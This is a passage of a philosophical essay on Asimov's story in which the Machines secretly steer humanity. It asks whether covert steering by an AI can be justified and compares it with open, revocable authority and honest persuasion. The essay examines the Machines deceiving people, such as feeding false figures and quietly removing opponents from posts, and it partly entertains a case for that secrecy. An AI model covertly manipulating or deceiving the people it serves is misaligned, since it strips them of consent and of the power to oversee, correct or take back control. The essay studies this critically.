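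De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare two explanations of why Sally isn't responsible. Some philosophers say she was subject to other agents' will. Others say the change bypassed her capacity to assess her values and decide whether to keep them. The second explanation doesn't depend on the psychologists' intentions. Its defenders can point to Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until a freak natural force transformed her. If Natalie is no more responsible than Sally, whether anyone intended the change doesn't seem to matter.

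Even if the second explanation is right, it doesn't support Calvin, because the conditions under which people are wronged aren't the same as those under which they stop being responsible. A rockfall and an enemy can break a man's leg in the same way, but only the enemy wrongs him. Similarly, Sally and Natalie may be equally blameless, but only Sally has somebody to complain about.

Another of Mele's examples also separates the two questions. Carl has sworn off snacks, and a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that, about once a day, give him a mild urge to eat one. He nearly always resists. When he does give in, Mele thinks it implausible that his responsibility depends on whether that day's urge came from the manipulator or arose normally. Carl can accept that the source of the urge makes no difference to his responsibility and still object to the messages.

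So an agent's intention can make something a wrong rather than a misfortune, even if it makes no difference to anyone's freedom. Calvin could accept this and ask why avoiding the wrong should count for much when the misfortunes were so terrible. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this. He accepts that oppression and domination require one agent to subject another to them, but he doesn't think it is always better to leave the future to unguided nature, which gave people smallpox and dementia. This is a good reason not to leave everything to chance, but it doesn't favour steering people in secret over steering them openly or letting them steer.

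Calvin also exaggerates how helpless people were. They were able to learn to build dams, predict storms and cure diseases because natural forces don't take countermeasures. Yudkowsky points out that gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people can learn how it works and use it for their own purposes. A river can't find out who is planning a dam and have him removed from his job, but the Machines do roughly that.

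Governments and advertisers already adjust their methods when people resist them. But they interfere with each other, and none of them can predict people well enough to block every form of resistance. Citizens who dislike what one of them is doing can often find another to help them oppose it.

### People who would die without the steering

The replies so far may look self-indulgent to anyone whose life depends on the Machines. Madame Szegeczowska welcomes peace after seven thousand years of war. If only secret steering can keep that peace, refusing it will get people killed. Those at risk could reasonably ask why other people's share in history matters more than their lives, and they would find little comfort in hearing that leaving the world unsteered doesn't wrong them.

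This is a strong argument against treating secret steering as absolutely wrong. It resembles the case of the interrogator and the hidden bomb. But as with Crutchfield's secret programme of moral enhancement, only the benefit that secrecy adds can justify it. The Machines keep the peace mainly by running the economy well, and everybody knows that they run it.

The extra benefit could still be enormous. Byerley fears that if people lose faith in the Machines and abandon them, the world will return to the law of the jungle. Open steering would then yield far less than 10 units a year, because the public would end it. This is the strongest case for secrecy, and the secrecy might be justified on balance. But it is also the case in which people would have the most serious complaint, because the whole purpose of the secrecy would be to keep them from making a decision that belongs to them.

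An open method can be harsher than a covert one. Byerley intends to dismiss every member of the Society from any responsible post and require applicants to swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that people will lose some basic civil liberties. The Machines quietly inconvenience a few of the leaders and leave everybody else free to join. Many members would suffer less from the Machines than from Byerley, but under Byerley they would have a law they could read and a Congress in which somebody might vote against it.

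### Whether the steerer could simply ask

A machine that understands people well enough to steer the whole world should be able to explain itself to them. AI systems can already change people's minds openly. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 different language models. Their attitudes moved by an average of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Models that supplied more facts were more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Simon doubts that this will give AI great influence in the near future, because it is hard to get people's attention outside an experiment.

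A machine like those in Asimov's story could get people's attention without much trouble, which makes its secrecy harder to defend. If people would agree to its plan once they knew the facts, it could tell them the facts. If they would still refuse, keeping the plan secret overrides their refusal.

Calvin would say that telling people spoils the benefit, because knowing that they aren't in control hurts them. But hurt pride is a small harm compared with so large a deception. And people could agree to the general arrangement without hearing about each intervention, much as shop staff accept that some customers are inspectors in disguise. They might dislike being told even about the general arrangement, but then they could vote against it.

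Three billion people will never all agree to anything, so even an open vote would leave a minority under a system it had rejected. But that minority would at least know what it was objecting to and could keep arguing. There may also be no time to ask people if a war is about to start. That could excuse a machine for acting first and explaining a month later, but hardly for keeping the secret for generations.

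If a machine can talk people into almost anything, their agreement shows very little, even if the machine was open about what it wanted. Simon says persuaders give people reasons they can inspect and reject. A machine that took this seriously could make its own proposal easier to reject by giving the Society for Humanity as much help in making its case as it gave its own supporters, and by having the world vote again every ten years. These measures, which a machine steering in secret could not take, wouldn't guarantee that people's agreement was their own, but a machine that wanted real consent would have reason to take them.

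### Authority that people hand over openly

People could also put machines in charge knowingly. Sparrow considers an AI that asks people what they want and then brings it about, as an executive carries out what a legislature has decided. He thinks the AI would still dominate them, because they could not overthrow it if it stopped doing what they wanted.

Such an arrangement still differs from secret steering because it requires no deception, and people could try to limit what they handed over or set a date for taking it back. Much of Sparrow's objection would no longer apply if they kept the power to take it back. Otherwise, an open transfer could leave their descendants as thoroughly dominated as secret steering would, and the descendants would never have agreed to it.

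Some cases fall between secret and open steering. For example, people know that the God Machine exists but not when it has changed somebody's mind. Yudkowsky's own suggestion is close to fully open. He thinks the least harmful way for a very powerful AI to help might be to give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand and use, and then not to meddle.

A machine that people have openly put in charge can also steer them secretly. The people in Asimov's story willingly let the Machines run the economy, and executives like Villafranca had good reason to follow their instructions. But when Villafranca accepted the Machine's figures for the canal, he was trusting it to work out how heavy rain would affect the digging. He had not agreed to let it give him the wrong figures for belonging to the Society for Humanity.
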